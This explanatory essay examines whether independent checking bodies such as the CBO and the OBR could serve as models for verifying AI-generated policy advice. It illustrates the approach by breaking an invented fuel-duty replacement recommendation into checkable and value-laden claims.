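# Independent scoring bodies as models for verifying AI policy advice

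## What independent scoring bodies do and why AI advice raises the question

Independent scoring bodies are public institutions that examine the analysis behind government proposals for decision-makers who cannot check it themselves. The most familiar is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which tells the US Congress what bills would cost. Others forecast the public finances, review the case for new regulations, or find out some years later what a programme achieved. All of them can be called "checking bodies".

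Officials now face the same difficulty with artificial intelligence. Suppose a ministry asks an AI system whether to replace a fuel subsidy with cash payments to poorer households. Within minutes the system returns a recommendation, a cost, an estimate of how many families would lose money and a page of references. The official can read all of it and still not know whether it is right. The cost may rest on an assumption mentioned once, in passing, and the recommendation may depend on a view of fairness that the text never states. Some of the references may not exist. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) explains that language models, the systems behind chatbots, produce confident and fluent text, which makes invented sources and figures hard to spot. A better system makes fewer errors, but the official still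 cannot tell which answers are wrong. "AI policy advice" here covers both the recommendation and the analysis behind it, where an AI system produced all or most of either.

### How legislatures came to need checkers

Legislatures have long had this problem with the executive, whose advice they could not check. A finance ministry has the tax records, the models and the staff, while the legislator who votes on its budget has a few aides. Legislators need their own experts more in the United States than in parliamentary systems, where civil servants in the executive develop more of the policy. Congress responded over the past century by building its own expert bodies, including the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office and the CBO, as Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap* recounts.

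These bodies narrowed the gap but did not close it. In 2014 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its *Principles for Independent Fiscal Institutions*, which acknowledge that the government often knows more than the checker, however much money the checker has. They therefore call for a legal guarantee of full and timely access to information, including the methods and assumptions behind a budget. In *Independent Fiscal Institutions*, the OECD economist Casey writes that finance ministries have more information and resources, while the independent institutions are more transparent and impartial.

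It is not unusual for a checker to know less than the party it checks. In budgeting, the gap is mainly in information, since economists in a budget office and in a ministry have much the same training and could swap jobs. An AI system may also be more capable than its checkers, and a right of access to documents does little to close a gap in ability.

### Four kinds of checking body

Budget offices serve a legislature. Congress created the CBO in 1974 to strengthen its own role in budget matters and to provide an alternative to figures from the President's budget office and other executive agencies. The law requires a cost estimate for nearly every bill that a full committee of either chamber approves, and the office publishes about a thousand estimates a year. For most tax provisions, it must use figures from the Joint Committee on Taxation, a committee of both chambers with its own staff.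 For example, the Joint Committee estimated the clean energy tax credits in the 2022 budget bill, and the CBO estimated the grants. The estimates are advisory, and the office does not recommend policies because, according to CBO's *An Introduction to the Congressional Budget Office* (2026), policy choices involve value judgments that the agency should not make.

A baseline is a projection of what would happen without a proposal. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) uses a ten-year baseline that generally assumes current law stays the same. A score is the official estimate of how much the proposal would change revenue, spending and borrowing relative to that baseline. If current law would raise $500 billion from a tax over ten years and a bill would increase that to $520 billion, its score is $20 billion of extra revenue. People commonly call the CBO Congress's scorekeeper, but the CBO reserves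 that word for the Budget Committees, which decide whether a bill breaks the budget rules.

The CBO does much of its checking in private. Its analysts answer thousands of requests for technical help each year, often with preliminary estimates that stay confidential until the proposal becomes public, and committees redraft their proposals in response. An official who has received AI advice would probably also want a private check before announcing a policy, which a body that only published verdicts could not offer.

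Fiscal councils monitor the public finances as a whole. Britain's, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), was created in 2010, and a 2011 Act requires it to examine and report on whether the public finances are sustainable. It operates at arm's length from the executive and explains its judgements to parliamentary committees. It produces a five-year forecast twice a year, and the government has said it intends to use the OBR's forecasts as the official ones for the annual Budget. According to its *Annual report and accounts 2025-26* (2026), the OBR also scrutinises and certifies the government's own estimates of what its policies will cost. Certifying an analysis means stating publicly that someone else's work meets a defined standard. The OBR may not examine alternative policies or comment on the merits of the government's choices.

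That last restriction would seriously limit checks on AI advice. An AI system asked what to do will normally compare several options, and the official relies on that comparison. The CBO can estimate the cost of each option, and every two years it publishes a volume of policy options. A body with the OBR's remit could confirm that the chosen option costs what the system estimated, but it could not comment on whether the system had dismissed a cheaper one for a bad reason.

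Regulatory reviewers examine proposed rules instead of budgets. A department that proposes a rule usually has to write an assessment of its costs, benefits and alternatives, called an impact assessment, which the reviewer checks before the rule goes ahead. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, part of the President's budget office, does this work in Washington, and the Regulatory Scrutiny Board does it for the European Commission in Brussels. Both serve the executive whose analysis they check, so they are less independent than the CBO. But they have more influence over the outcome, because a poor review can send a draft back. The agency or the Commission still writes the rule and decides whether to regulate.

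Audit offices mostly look backwards. The Government Accountability Office works for Congress and the National Audit Office reports to the UK Parliament; both audit public money and publish studies of whether programmes gave value for it. The OECD distinguishes auditors, who work after the event, from fiscal institutions, which look ahead. Departments are free to reject an audit office's recommendations, and British law bars the National Audit Office from questioning the merits of policy objectives. Audit findings also come too late for the decision at hand. Nobody can check how a single forecast turned out on the day it arrives, but an auditor could later check the outcomes of a hundred past recommendations from one AI system.

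Checking bodies can also contest an analysis by publishing a reasoned finding that it is wrong or unsupported. The CBO does something close to this most springs, when it re-estimates the President's budget with its own forecast and methods, which lets Congress compare the two sets of figures.

### Recommendations and vetoes

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) keeps a register of independent fiscal institutions, which include budget offices like the CBO and councils like the OBR. Alonso, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Fiscal Council Dataset*, count 54 at the end of 2024, more than three times as many as at the time of the global financial crisis. Belgium and the Netherlands have two each, so the 54 institutions are spread across 52 countries, or about a quarter of the IMF's members according to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *The IMF's Advice on Fiscal Rules and Institutions*.

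The CBO and the OBR are not typical of this group. The IMF working paper *Fiscal Rules and Fiscal Councils* (2025) sets out what the councils' mandates contain:

| Task in the mandate | Share of fiscal councils |
|---|---|
| Assessing forecasts | 81% |
| Monitoring fiscal rules | 78% |
| Policy recommendations | 74% |
| Long-term sustainability | 63% |
| Costing of measures | 39% |
| Preparing forecasts | 31% |

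Most councils are allowed to recommend policy, but only a minority have a mandate to estimate its cost. Even fewer, about a tenth, include cost estimates in their published reports. These figures describe what the law provides, and practice may differ.

The figure for recommendations seems to conflict with the OECD guidelines, which would keep such bodies out of "any normative policy-making responsibilities" so that nobody suspects them of taking sides. The kind of recommendation partly explains this. Austria's council advises on corrective measures when the budget strays from national or European fiscal rules, and Sweden's recommends how fast the government should return to its own targets. In both cases, the council takes the goal from the government and comments on how to reach it. A body for AI advice could work within the same limit, provided that ministers had stated a goal. If it also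 recommended policies of its own, somebody would have to check its analysis, as with any other adviser.

These institutions generally have no veto. The OECD describes their influence as persuasive rather than coercive. They publish their findings, the press reports them, and a government that carries on regardless damages its reputation. Hungary is an exception. Its three-member council, which includes the head of the state audit office and the governor of the central bank, tests whether the budget meets the constitutional debt rule and must consent before parliament takes the final vote. That veto is tied to one numerical question. A veto over a recommendation whose merits depend partly on values would be much harder to justify.

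### How governments use AI advice so far

There are still few clear public examples of AI in government policymaking. The clearest is in the United Arab Emirates, which launched an AI adviser to its Cabinet in September 2026. *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins* (Al Amir, 2026) gives the aim as faster, more accurate and more efficient decisions. TAG 91.1's *UAE Cabinet adopts AI Advisor System to support decision-making* adds that the system should speed up both the study and the implementation of projects and initiatives. The system's role therefore includes at least analysis, and the word "adviser" suggests that it also makes recommendations. Emirati specialists who spoke to the newspaper Al Bayan also stressed speed and efficiency, according to the headline of its article *خبراء إماراتيون* (2026) ("Emirati experts"). Speed is a benefit, but if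 studying a project takes hours instead of weeks, a check that takes weeks will finish after the decision has been made.

In a much smaller British case from November 2026, a Downing Street aide asked ChatGPT for comments on a draft of a speech that Prime Minister Andy Burnham was to give to Welsh Labour. EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* reports that the government said it did not use the suggestions. Feedback on a speech is not strictly policy advice. The case is relevant mainly because it came to light through photographs in the Mail on Sunday, and a checking body cannot examine advice that it does not know about.

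Other governments have published limits on AI use. Irish departments let civil servants use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to questions from members of parliament or the media, according to *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026). Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet has committed to a looser rule, that AI must not be the final decision-maker on government advice and services. This wording comes from *Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet*, a page on APS AI Tracker, a website that follows such commitments and uses a language model to summarise the changes. The Australian rule allows AI to do the analysis and draft the recommendation, as long as a person makes the decision.

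Researchers are testing language models on the whole task of writing recommendations for public bodies. *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026) evaluates how well the models do this, with the stated aim of helping practitioners rather than replacing them.

Human review of AI advice is a safeguard only if the reviewer does some checking. Fourie and colleagues want policymakers to treat a model's output as unverified until someone has compared it with the original sources and tested it against expert judgement, and they want a named person to answer for each decision. They followed their own advice by verifying the facts in their paper themselves, though a language model helped to collect and synthesise the material and drafted the summary table. A ministry with a deadline often cannot do the checking that three academics can do for a short paper in their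 own field. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) also points to evidence that people tend to defer to algorithmic recommendations even when their job is to question them. Its suggested remedies include random audits to identify officials who approve recommendations faster than anyone could read them. Such audits would not help an official who reads every page but lacks the means to test the numbers.

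### Proposals for a checking body

Published proposals from governments or scholars for a public body to check AI policy advice are hard to find, though one may well exist. Several proposals are similar.

*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) makes the closest proposal, an independent body with regulatory authority over general-purpose AI in policing. The body would build up the evidence needed for responsible use and decide when there is enough of it. Vendors want to sell, police forces have already spent the money, and governments have promised savings, so the paper argues that none of them is well placed to find a tool unfit. The same incentives apply when a ministry has bought an AI adviser. The paper also concedes that a single expert body may become the only one able to judge its own evaluations, and it relies on detailed publication of methods and reasoning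 to let outsiders judge them too.

*Who Can Say No?* (2026), by contrast, proposes a body with no power to stop anything. It would read what named organisations say about who controls the most advanced AI systems and publish a judgement on whether their answers withstand scrutiny. It would dissolve after two years if no laboratory or fund took part. Like a fiscal council, it would rely on publicity, but its subject would be control over AI rather than the content of advice.

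*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) argues for independent evaluation of what AI systems tell people on consequential topics. According to the paper, developers cannot credibly grade their own products and regulators rarely have the expertise to set the criteria, so independent professionals should set them and automated judges should apply them at scale. A checking body might adopt this method. It suits questions on which experts agree about what a good answer contains, but they often don't agree on that for policy recommendations.

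Other work is about related institutions. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) is about how to design outside verifiers, and the Belfer Center (2026) proposes a Congressional Futures Office to rebuild scientific and technical expertise inside Congress.

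## Deciding which parts of a recommendation can be checked

Any policy recommendation mixes statements that a clerk could look up with others that no evidence can settle. A checking body has to separate them first. Otherwise it will rule on ministers' values, or refuse to check the arithmetic because the conclusion is a matter of opinion.

### Sorting the claims

The checker first splits sentences into claims that could each be right or wrong on their own. For example, "Falling fuel duty revenue makes a road charge unavoidable" contains a forecast that revenue will fall and a judgement that every other response is worse. Most of the resulting claims belong to one of five kinds.

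A checker can look up facts about the present, such as a tax rate. Calculations apply stated rules to stated numbers, so anyone who repeats the steps should get the same answer. The checker can compare forecasts with what later happens. Causal claims describe the difference a policy makes. Value judgements cover whose interests count, how much risk is acceptable and which options deserved consideration.

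Forecasts and causal claims are easy to confuse. "Dealers will sell a million electric cars next year" is a forecast, which can be checked against the sales figures. "The charge will reduce sales by 100,000" is a causal claim. It compares a future with the charge to one without it, and only one of them will happen. The claim could be true even if sales rose every year.

The checker should also note which claims the recommendation depends on. Some errors would not change the recommendation, and a body with a few analysts and a deadline does not have time to look for them all.

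### A road charge, claim by claim

Suppose the British government asks an AI system how to keep taxing motorists as they switch to electric cars. The system advises abolishing fuel duty, the tax on petrol and diesel, in April 2028 and charging every car and van 6p a mile instead. It compares this plan with leaving fuel duty alone and with raising it. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) puts fuel duty receipts at £24 billion for 2026-27.

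| Claim in the advice | Kind | What would settle it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| The main rate of fuel duty is 52.95p a litre | Fact | The published rate | Minutes |
| The annual roadworthiness test can supply mileage readings for every car | Fact | The testing rules | A day |
| A petrol car that does 40 miles to the gallon pays about 6p a mile in fuel duty | Calculation | Repeating the sum | Minutes |
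| Without reform, fuel duty revenue will halve in real terms during the 2030s | Forecast | Tax receipts | Ten years or more |
| The charge will raise £24 billion in its first year | Forecast | Tax receipts | Mid-2029 |
| The charge will reduce electric car sales by 100,000 over five years | Causal claim | A comparison with sales had there been no charge | Never directly |
| Owners of electric cars will drive less because of the charge | Causal claim | Mileage records, if some areas start before others | Two or three years after the start |
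| Drivers should pay for distance, not for fuel | Value judgement | A decision by ministers | When they decide |
| Steadier revenue is worth some lost electric car sales | Value judgement | A decision by ministers | When they decide |
| The charge is the best option | Value judgement, resting on the options compared | A missing option could refute it; ministers must decide what "best" means | Days to find a missing option |

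The facts and calculations take little time to check, but checking them can still change the assessment of a recommendation. For example, the government plans a smaller per-mile charge of its own. TransportXtra's *Pay per mile tax could slow down transition to electric vehicles* explains that officials will read mileage at the existing annual MOT test, but that new cars will need a separate yearly check. So the claim about "every car" is wrong, and the plan needs a procedure that the system did not mention.

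The 6p figure is right. A gallon is about 4.55 litres, so a car that does 40 miles to the gallon burns 0.114 litres a mile, and the duty on that is 6p. But a car that does 60 miles to the gallon pays 4p a mile, and one that does 30 pays 8p. Over 8,500 miles a year, a flat 6p charge would cost the owner of the more economical car about £170 extra and save the other owner about as much. A checker who only repeated the system's sum would miss these differences, because the system used the example of a car whose owner would pay the same either way.

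Much of the revenue forecast can also be tested now. At 6p a mile, the charge needs 400 billion chargeable miles to raise £24 billion, and the checker can compare that mileage with official traffic statistics in an afternoon. The advice also omits the value added tax (VAT) that drivers pay on the duty itself, which adds 10.59p a litre according to the OBR's *Fuel duties*. Abolishing the duty would therefore cost the Treasury up to £4.8 billion, or a fifth, on top of the £24 billion, unless the new charge also carried VAT. The true VAT loss would be smaller because many businesses reclaim the tax.

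The forecast for the 2030s will take much longer to test. Carbon Brief's *UK budget 2025 key climate and energy announcements* (2025) reports a matching OBR projection, in which receipts halve in real terms in the 2030s and come close to zero by 2050. The checker also needs to establish what "without reform" means. The OBR's shorter forecast has receipts peaking at £27 billion in 2028-29, assuming the rate rises to 60.59p in July 2027. Governments have put off or cancelled planned rises since 2011, and if they do so again, receipts will be about £4 billion a year lower on average. The checker cannot determine whether the planned rises will happen, but it can ask whether the system assumed they would.

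The causal claims are even harder to check, as the government's own per-mile charge on electric cars shows. From April 2028, owners of battery electric cars will pay 3p a mile on top of existing taxes, while fuel duty stays in place. *Government confirms it will introduce per mile electric vehicle levy from 2028* (BusinessGreen, 2026) reports industry warnings that the charge could slow the switch to electric cars. *OBR on changes to the taxation of electric vehicles* (Moran, 2025) reproduces the OBR's official estimate that the charge would reduce electric car sales by about 440,000 over the forecast period. The OBR expected other measures in the same Budget, such as a larger purchase grant, to offset 320,000 of these, leaving a net loss of 120,000.

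Nobody will be able to work out that number from the sales figures. Manufacturers must meet a quota for electric cars that rises to 80% of sales in 2030, so they may respond to the charge by cutting electric car prices or selling fewer petrol cars. Fuel prices have also risen since the estimate, and by October 2026 the OBR expected this to make drivers switch to electric cars faster. The charge may therefore have reduced sales even if they beat the forecast.

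A checker could at least have caught an error in the estimate as first published. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2025) originally gave the offset as 130,000, which implied a net loss of 310,000 sales, and the OBR corrected it the same day.

Recommendations often mix facts and value judgements in the same sentence. The Treasury's case for the charge, quoted by Carbon Brief, says that all vehicles wear out the roads, that petrol and diesel drivers pay fuel duty and that electric car drivers pay no equivalent. A checker can confirm all of that. The Treasury also describes fuel duty as the petrol driver's "fair share", but what counts as fair depends on what the tax is for. If it is only for roads, electric car drivers should arguably pay as much as petrol drivers, but if it is also for pollution, they should pay less. The checker can point out that the argument relies on one of these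 views and leave ministers to choose between them.

### The argument against copying budget offices

Checking ten claims does not produce a verdict on the recommendation. A sceptic could say that budget offices manage to give a single answer only because of features that AI advice lacks. The argument has six steps:

1. Scoring works because the question is narrow: what would this bill do to revenue, spending and borrowing?
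2. The answer comes in one unit, money.
3. The parties agree the rules before they see the estimate.
4. Outcomes later show how good the estimates were.
5. Open-ended AI advice lacks some or all of these features.
6. A score of AI advice would therefore be incomplete, or would hide value choices inside a number.

Budget scorers answer a narrow question, but they need a wide range of assumptions to do it. *Broken Budgeting*, by the Yale law professor Natasha Sarin, gives the example of President Biden's plan for universal preschool. To estimate its cost, the scorekeepers had to judge which states would join and how many parents would enrol their children, and decide whether to count the extra hours those parents might work. They estimated $109 billion over a decade. "Should we replace fuel duty?" is much broader than "What would preschool cost?", but it too breaks down into narrow questions,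 as the table shows. Answering those questions still leaves the step from the findings to the recommendation, which budget offices do not score either.

Budget scores share a common unit, money, but official bodies also publish estimates in other units. The OBR estimates car sales and jobs, and the CBO estimated how many people would lack health insurance under the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health reform. Estimators can use whatever unit suits the claim, but they have no agreed way to add lost electric car sales to pounds of revenue. So the sceptic is right that a broad recommendation cannot have a single total unless somebody sets the weights.

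Agreed rules make scores comparable but not necessarily correct. Elmendorf, Hubbard and Williams (2024) note that the CBO, the President's budget office and the congressional Budget Committees developed guidelines that exclude some policy effects from official estimates. Estimates for anti-fraud work, for example, often leave out the money it would recover. In Britain, by contrast, the OBR in October 2026 counted £0.4 billion of extra revenue in 2031-32 from a plan to hire more tax compliance staff, and sooner. Under the American guidelines, as Sarin describes them, the official score would include the salaries but not the extra tax. Two respected bodies would report opposite effects on borrowing from the same sort of policy, without either making a mistake. Rules for AI advice could be agreed too, but they would involve more choices of this sort.

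The claim that outcomes become visible later is the weakest part of the argument, though it holds for totals. The OBR compares its forecasts with results, most recently in its *Forecast evaluation report* (2026), and these comparisons show which forecasts deserve trust. Its last ten forecasts of capital gains tax made a year ahead missed by 24.5% on average, compared with 4.3% for all receipts.

It does not hold for the effect of a single policy, which is what a score estimates. The OBR expected an expansion of free childcare in England to raise employment by 60,000. By June 2026 the number of users was 17% above the education department's target, but the OBR still could not say whether its employment estimate was right, since some parents might have worked similar hours anyway. The housing forecast has the same problem. The OBR cut its projection of new homes by 190,000 but kept its estimate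 of how many the government's planning reforms would add, because it attributed the fall to construction costs and other regulation. That explanation may well be correct, but it can't be proved by counting finished houses.

Budget scores therefore rest on counterfactuals, meaning what would have happened under a different policy, which nobody ever observes. The same is true of AI advice. But the OBR can learn from its errors because it forecasts fuel duty twice a year with the same basic model, which starts from distance driven and adjusts for electric cars and fuel efficiency. An AI adviser that answers a different question every week provides fewer chances to learn, although its forecasts could be recorded and grouped by type.

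### Labelling what cannot be scored

A checking body could score the checkable claims in a recommendation and label the rest, rather than scoring everything or nothing as the sceptic assumes it must. The OBR already does a version of this. It gives every certified costing an uncertainty rating, and in October 2026 it listed seven measures with a "high" rating. When the government changed the details of one policy after the deadline, the OBR used the government's figure and stated that it had not certified that figure. In a report on the road charge, a checking body could likewise say that the rate is correct, that the revenue figure omits VAT, that the effect on car sales is very uncertain, and that the choice between taxing distance and taxing fuel belongs to ministers.

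But people drop the labels. Sarin shows how much a single number can leave out. The Joint Committee on Taxation estimated that raising the top tax rate on long-term capital gains to 25% would bring in $123.4 billion over ten years. That estimate depends heavily on how much investors delay selling assets when the rate rises, and Sarin recalculated it with different values for that assumption. If investors do not respond at all, the increase raises $557.5 billion. With the strongest response Sarin considers, the government loses $1.1 billion. Two values nearer the middle of the range, 0.39 and 0.64, still give $300 billion and $148 billion.

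The CBO usually did not publish the range, though doing so seems the obvious remedy. Sarin quotes Doug Elmendorf, then the office's director, explaining that people who want a low estimate cite the bottom of the range and people who want a high one cite the top. This practical objection would apply with more force to AI advice, which contains more uncertain claims. A ministry that likes a recommendation will quote the part that passed. The body could reduce the risk by putting the unscored claims in the same sentence as the verdict, so that nobody can quote one without the other, but it cannot control what ministers leave out of a speech.

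### Neutral inputs and skewed outputs

Sarin's larger complaint is that even when impartial staff follow their rules exactly, the process can be "neutral in its inputs without being neutral in its outputs". American scorekeepers report what a policy costs the government, usually over ten years. A tax cut and a programme for small children both appear as costs, but most of the benefit to the children comes after those ten years or never appears in the budget. Sarin, a former Treasury official in the Biden administration, concludes that the rules work against progressive policies.

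The main example is the child tax credit, a payment to families through the tax system. In 2021 Congress raised it for one year, to as much as $3,600 per child, and let the poorest families receive the full amount even if they owed little or no tax. Child poverty fell by 46% that year, to a record low of about 5%, according to Census Bureau figures that Sarin cites. Alongside this fact, Sarin reports a causal claim, that 90% of the fall came from the larger credit.

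The Biden administration then proposed making the change permanent, and the senior Republican on the House tax committee asked the Joint Committee for an analysis. The Joint Committee first estimated the cost conventionally, counting many changes in behaviour but holding the size of the economy fixed, and arrived at $1.25 trillion over ten years. It also ran a version that allowed for some effects on the economy, though how far scores should include such effects is disputed. In that version, parents with more income worked somewhat less, annual growth fell by 0.04 percentage points, and the cost rose by $113 billion.

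The Joint Committee disclosed what its models left out, including any long-run benefit from lower child poverty. Opponents still cited the analysis as proof that the credit would harm the economy. Congress let the larger credit lapse, and child poverty more than doubled in 2022, an increase of five million children.

This is good evidence that a disclosed omission can disappear from a debate, but weaker evidence that the omission decided the vote. Senator Joe Manchin, whose support the bill needed, reportedly wanted a lower cost and a work requirement, and an estimate of the benefits to children might not have changed a view about who deserves help. The missing benefits are also hard to estimate. Sarin cites research that puts the cost of child poverty at nearly 4% of GDP a year, but the researchers could not separate the effect of low income from that of schools, neighbourhoods and parents.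 The Joint Committee also left out an effect that would have made the credit look worse, which is that parents might lose skills by leaving work.

The tilt Sarin describes is real, though "progressive" may not be the best word for it. A ten-year budget window penalises any policy that costs money early and brings benefits late, including flood defences and basic research as well as payments to children. Equitable Growth's *Budget analyses of U.S. income support programs must incorporate long-term benefits* makes the same criticism of CBO scores for aid to poor families. The American Prospect complains that Washington has a budget office but no "Congressional Quality of Life Office", so the one effect with an official number tends to dominate.

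A body that checked AI advice would have this problem too. Suppose it could verify costs within a week but social benefits only after ten years. Its reports would contain many confirmed costs and unconfirmed benefits, and cautious ministers would learn to prefer recommendations that save money, even if no analyst was biased.

### Why scorekeepers keep a narrow remit

Sarin also explains that politicians trust the scores, which everyone knows are uncertain, because they believe the people producing them don't take sides. Sarin cites Philip Joyce, a historian of the CBO, who describes how its staff chose to act as arbiters rather than recommend policies. The American Prospect is hostile to the system but concedes that even the CBO's critics call the agency a relatively honest broker.

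Scorekeepers would find that reputation harder to keep if they had a wider remit. To weigh a fall in child poverty against its cost, a scorekeeper must decide what the fall is worth, and anyone who disagrees with that value has a reason to reject the whole report. The work would also take staff that budget offices do not have. Sarin acknowledges the value of neutrality and the shortage of capacity, and leaves open whether scorekeepers or some other body should do the wider analysis.

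The defenders of a narrow remit are right about weights but less convincing about counts. To estimate the cost of the Affordable Care Act, the CBO had to work out how many people would gain insurance, so publishing that number required no new judgement about what insurance is worth. The OBR's figure for lost electric car sales also came out of its revenue estimate. A checking body could publish such counts next to the cost, each in its own unit, without adding them up. This would answer part of Sarin's complaint at little risk to the body's reputation. It would not help with benefits that don't need to be estimated to find the cost, such as the adult earnings of children who escape poverty.

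### Options that nobody listed

A recommendation can be poor even if every checkable claim in it is true, because the system may have compared the wrong options. In the invented advice, the AI system considered leaving fuel duty alone, raising it, and replacing it with a charge on all cars and vans. It did not consider keeping fuel duty and charging only electric cars, which is the policy the government has adopted. That option raises money from drivers who pay no fuel duty and changes nothing for owners of petrol cars. It may or may not be better, but ministers who read the advice would not know it existed.

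A recommendation may be flawed because of the question that prompted it. An official who asks "Should we replace fuel duty with a road charge?" has already excluded most of the alternatives, and a system that answers the question as asked will not bring them back. The child tax credit debate went wrong in a similar way, because the Joint Committee answered a request from a member of Congress that did not cover the effect on poverty. A checker therefore needs to see the instructions the system received as well as its answer.

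The OBR may not examine alternatives, so it could do little directly about a missing option. But Parliament also requires it to report risks. The OBR has to assume that fuel duty will rise as announced, but as part of its risk reporting it also estimates that borrowing would be £4.3 billion higher in 2029-30 if ministers froze the rate yet again. A checking body with a similarly strict remit could report an obvious missing option as a risk to the recommendation, without saying which option it preferred.

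A checking body could also require the system to list the options it rejected and its reasons, then compare that list with current policy, the smallest change that would meet the same goal, and policies other governments have tried. The body can show that a list is incomplete by finding one good option that it omits, but no amount of searching can show that a list is complete. It can therefore contest a set of options but should never certify one.

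## Making an independent estimate or certifying someone else's

For each claim it can test, a checking body must choose between making its own estimate and examining the calculations that came with the advice. The CBO makes its own estimates. The OBR mostly examines estimates that government departments have drafted. In the Netherlands, the Bureau for Economic Policy Analysis (CPB), a state-funded forecaster independent of ministers, estimates the effects that parties' manifestos would have if they became policy.

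### How the CBO makes an estimate

CBO begins most estimates when a committee approves a bill, though committees and party leaders can ask for one earlier. Individual members can email a draft and get preliminary feedback if an analyst has time. According to CBO's *Testimony on the Congressional Budget Office's Baseline Projections and Cost Estimates* (2018), the law sets these priorities so that analysts work first on the bills most likely to receive active consideration.

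The analysts take the bill as written, ignoring what its sponsors say they meant and any amendments that may follow. Their interpretation of the text can by itself determine the cost estimate. CBO (2025) describes a 2019 bill clarifying that the Indian Health Service must treat Native Americans in certain detention centres wherever they normally live. The Service thought the bill could require it to provide far more care, with longer clinic hours and extra staff. The CBO concluded that the bill only cleared up confusion about who was responsible, and estimated no significant cost.

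Next, the analysts compare the bill with the baseline. CBO's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that they immediately take into account any court ruling or final regulation that has changed the outlook since the last baseline. They also estimate how people, companies and states would respond. In 2012, the Supreme Court in effect let states choose whether to expand Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes. The CBO estimated what share of the affected population lived in states that would expand fully, partly or not at all, without trying to predict each state's choice, and aimed for the middle of the likely outcomes. Most estimates leave out feedback from the wider economy.

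Reviewers at several levels of the office then check the draft, partly for consistency with the baseline and with other estimates. CBO sends the estimate to the bill's sponsor and the relevant committees, and posts it online soon after with an explanation of its basis. CBO notes that the preliminary figures committees receive in private do not go through the same review. A committee that redrafts a bill around one of them may find that the published figure differs.

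### A worked example

Larger tax credits for people who buy health insurance through the Affordable Care Act's marketplaces expired at the end of 2025. In January 2026 the CBO estimated the cost of a bill to extend them through 2028. *Estimated Budgetary Effects of H.R. 1834* (2026) projects that the bill would add $80.6 billion to deficits over ten years, with $63.1 billion in extra spending and $17.5 billion in lost revenue. Almost all of the increase would come in the first four years.

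| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition to the deficit (fiscal years) | $13.1bn | $31.8bn | $29.5bn | $6.3bn |
| Additional people with insurance | 0.1m | 3.0m | 4.0m | 1.1m |
| Change in benchmark premiums, before the credit | None | −5.7% | −9.0% | −3.3% |

The behavioural estimates explain much of this pattern. The CBO assumed the bill would become law in January 2026. By then insurers had set that year's premiums, and the enrolment period would close before shoppers saw the lower prices, so few people would gain cover in the first year. In 2028, 6.2 million more people would use the marketplaces, but 2.1 million fewer would have insurance through an employer and 0.5 million fewer would buy it elsewhere. Public programmes would cover 0.4 million more, so the total number of people with insurance would rise by 4 million. Premiums would fall because the people who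 joined would be healthier, on average, than those already enrolled.

A legislator can use these figures to calculate amounts that the CBO did not publish. For example, the bill would cost roughly $10,000 for each additional year of insurance, though part of that money would go to people who would have had insurance anyway. But the figures come without ranges, so the legislator cannot tell whether a cost of $60 billion or $100 billion would be surprising. The total also leaves out interest on the extra borrowing, as such estimates normally do.

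The CBO does explain in general terms why its estimates can be wrong. Its primer for legislators describes six common sources of uncertainty, with examples from past bills.

| Source of uncertainty | Example | How the CBO handled it |
|---|---|---|
| Broad wording | A study of the condition of every public school | Assumed that officials would use existing data, surveys and a sample of inspections, not extensive site visits |
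| Too little data | A royalty on minerals from federal land, where the government lacks full production figures | Combined a report on Nevada gold, national production data and maps of mines |
| Behaviour | More time for service members to decide whether to pay towards an education benefit | Assumed that 75% would pay and 25% would not |
| The baseline | A cap on increases in food benefits | Compared it with the increases it expected from official reviews in 2027 and 2032 |
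| Who is eligible | Disability pay for more veterans who served off Vietnam | Started with the number who served there, then estimated how many were alive, ill and not already receiving the money |
| Future events | A fund for cleaning up spills of hazardous materials | Assumed about 80 spills a year at an average of $230,000 each |

All six would affect AI policy advice, and broad wording would probably cause the most trouble. A bill has to specify who gets what and from when, but a recommendation can be as broad as "introduce a road charge". Somebody would have to supply the rate, the exemptions and the start date before a checking body could estimate the revenue. If the checking body chose these details itself, it would be estimating its own policy instead of the one the AI recommended.

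### What an independent estimate costs

*How CBO Supports the Congress*, by the CBO's director, Swagel (2024), gives the office's budget as $70 million and its staff as about 270. The office published 779 cost estimates in 2025, according to CBO (2026), fewer than the thousand or so that it calls typical. Dividing the budget by 779 gives about $90,000 per estimate. The true average is probably well below this, since the budget also paid for the baseline, 102 reports and other publications, and responses to thousands of requests for technical help. Another 270 estimates were in preparation at the end of 2025.

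How long an estimate takes depends heavily on whether the office has studied the subject before. CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of S. 3385, the Lower Health Care Costs Act* (2025) came out in December, two days after a senator introduced the bill, which contained the same extension of the health insurance credits. The office had already analysed a permanent extension in September. But when a member of Congress asked about a bill on payments for cancer drugs and other complex therapies, CBO (2026) replied in January that it expected to have a range of estimated effects by late spring.

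The sponsor of a bill supplies the text and has no control over the estimate. But the CBO depends on executive agencies for data. Swagel told Congress that the office had more than 20 active agreements for using agencies' data, and that negotiating or renewing one could take from two weeks to more than a year. A new body for verifying AI policy advice would have to begin these negotiations long before it needed the data.

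### How the OBR certifies a costing

In Britain, the department responsible for a policy usually drafts the estimate, known as a costing. It writes a note describing the measure, the tax or spending it would affect, the method, any adjustment for changes in behaviour and the main uncertainties. Staff at the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) question the department about the note and ask for changes. In March 2025, staff or the OBR's three-member Budget Responsibility Committee requested more information or changes for almost every draft. If the OBR is satisfied by the deadline, it certifies the costing as "reasonable and central", meaning that the method is sound and the true figure is as likely to be higher as lower.

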